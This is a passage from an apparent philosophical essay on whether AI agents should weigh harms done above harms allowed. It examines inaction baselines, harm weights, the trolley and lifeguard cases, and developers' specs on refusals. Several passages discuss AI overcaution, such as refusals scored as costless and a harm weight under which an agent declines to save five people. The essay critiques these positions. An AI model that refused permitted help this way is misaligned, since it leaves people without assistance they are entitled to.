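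Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising increases can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want. The argument from ignorance also depends on the default course being reasonably safe. That is a fair assumption in a tidy living room, but in a burning house even a robot that knows little can be fairly sure that leaving things alone will end badly.

### Who can be held responsible

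It is usually easier to identify the person who did something harmful than everyone who could have prevented it. This is a practical reason to punish omissions less, and it doesn't depend on any feeling that acts are worse than omissions.

This argument applies only when many people could have helped and none of them had the job of helping. In Ben's case, it is easy to tell who left the heater off. Machines may also be easier to hold to account for omissions than people are, because a company can log a chatbot's refusal as easily as its answer. And a reason to punish omissions leniently doesn't settle how an agent should act, because letting a stranger drown can be wrong even if the person who does it is hard to catch.

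With an inaction baseline, even the person most obviously responsible can count as having done no harm. In another case that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so by the simple formula Alice does him no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They compare the theft with a case in which neither Alice nor Eve steals the clubs. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so by the formula Alice harms him.

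This gives the right verdict, but somebody has to decide which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues describe two cases that show why this decision matters. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Both cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the first and may deny that she does in the second. A formula based only on causal structure can't distinguish them until someone has judged what Alice should be held responsible for.

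### How much morality can demand

If every failure to help counted as a harm, people would be accountable all their lives for the rescues they hadn't carried out. This is a strong reason to let them measure their duties from a baseline like inaction, at least when helping would require a large sacrifice.

But a limit on how much people must sacrifice only permits them to do nothing, while a harm weight can forbid them to act. With *w* = 6, the agent in the model must not kill one person to save five, even if it is willing to. A bystander who wants to divert the trolley isn't asking to be spared a burden. Acting also requires no sacrifice from the agent in the model, so the limit has no bearing on whether *w* should exceed 1.

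The limit may also apply differently to artificial agents. If a machine has no life to protect, it doesn't need the freedom to put its own projects first, although its operator still has to pay for its time and computing power. An operator could reasonably decide that a system built to schedule deliveries shouldn't spend time looking for people to help. That decision limits the system's job, but it doesn't justify ignoring a fire in the warehouse.

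### The lifeguard and the driver

Suppose a lifeguard stays in his chair while a swimmer drowns a few metres away. If the baseline is what happens when he does nothing, he has caused no harm. But the considerations that were supposed to support that baseline all count against him here. The swimmer has a claim to his help, the lifeguard can see what will happen if he doesn't act, everyone knows the rescue was his job, and he agreed to make this kind of effort when he took the post.

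An inaction baseline gives an even stranger result for a driver who lets go of the wheel on a bend. Doing nothing in this case means not steering, so the baseline is a crash. Compared with that baseline, steering round the bend benefits the passengers, and letting go does them no harm. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their own method. An agent driving along a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because in the baseline the car has crashed. Giving the penalty more weight would make matters worse, since every turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road is a departure from the baseline.

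Defenders of baselines can reply that the comparison should be with expected conduct. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a possible baseline for the driving agent, though they warn that this kind of baseline is hard to define in a way that works for every task. Richens and colleagues allow any default action or policy. They would measure the harm done by a medicine against a placebo, and the harm done by a negligent doctor against standard practice. On this view, the lifeguard harms the swimmer because a lifeguard should be expected to go in.

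The reply handles both cases, but "expected" can mean usual or required. If it means usual, a lifeguard does no harm by sleeping on a beach where lifeguards usually sleep, and a thief who steals every day can treat stealing as his default. If it means required, the verdicts are better, but the baseline then depends on what people owe each other. Richens and colleagues accept this in their golf examples, where Alice's obligation to Bob determines which default to use.

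The size of this concession depends on the harm weight, as the trolley problem shows. Some people think a bystander should let the trolley run towards the five people, so for them that is the expected conduct. Others think he should divert it towards the one person. The table scores each departure from the expected conduct.

| Harm weight | Diverting, if he is expected to let it run | Letting it run, if he is expected to divert |
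|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 − 1 = 4, so divert | 1 − 5 = −4, so divert |
| 6 | 5 − 6 = −1, so let it run | 1 − 30 = −29, so divert |

The choice of baseline makes no difference when the harm weight is 1, but when it is 6, each side's baseline produces the answer that side already held. Someone who already believes that the bystander should not intervene can express that belief through the baseline, but can't use it to persuade anyone who disagrees.

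Expected conduct is still a sensible baseline for a machine with a definite job. People can agree that a lifeguard must swim and a driver must steer without agreeing about trolley problems, and a designer can build those duties in. The method fails in the cases philosophers argue about, where no job description settles what the agent should do.

### What developers say about refusing

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to doing nothing is to refuse a request for help. An inaction baseline gives every refusal a harm score of zero, even though the chatbot gives up whatever benefit an answer would have brought.

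In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company says that the risk of excessive caution is just as real as the risk of harm, and that Claude shouldn't treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It asks Claude to weigh possible harms against the benefits of answering, including educational, creative, economic and emotional ones.

This rules out a model that refuses whenever it sees any risk, but it doesn't rule out a harm weight. An agent with *w* = 6 can agree that if it refuses to save five people, their deaths are as real as the one it would cause by saving them. It would still refuse, because it counts that one death as six.

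OpenAI has approached the question more through rules about when a model may refuse. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructed models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion, an answer that helps as far as it safely can. Helping is therefore the default, and a refusal needs a reason. The company had gone further on controversial subjects earlier that year. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes its view that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

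In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A model can usually stay within a boundary by doing nothing, but a refusal can also have foreseeable consequences, as when a patient gets no answer about a dangerous combination of drugs.

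*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule from the new Spec that models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since side effects can hardly be real if the main ones aren't. OpenAI also now lets users override the principle about controlling side effects. This treats an undisturbed world as something the user can give up, which is closer to the argument from people's claims than to a fixed moral weight on harm.

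Other passages that Mowshowitz quotes fit the same reading. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of his regret as his decision. OpenAI's reason is that a model undermines people's control over their own lives when it privately decides what they really want. That is a reason not to interfere with the user's choice, which in this case requires the model to act, because refusing to help send the email would be interference.

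Anthropic's approach calls for judging the downsides in each case, while OpenAI's relies more on defaults and exceptions. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a chatbot rarely has to choose between a full answer and none. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* discusses a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration or building explosives. OpenAI used to train models mainly to decide whether to refuse such requests, but with GPT-5 it began training them to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. It reports that both safety and helpfulness improved. A reversed-default pair doesn't allow such an answer, because it offers only one act and one omission.
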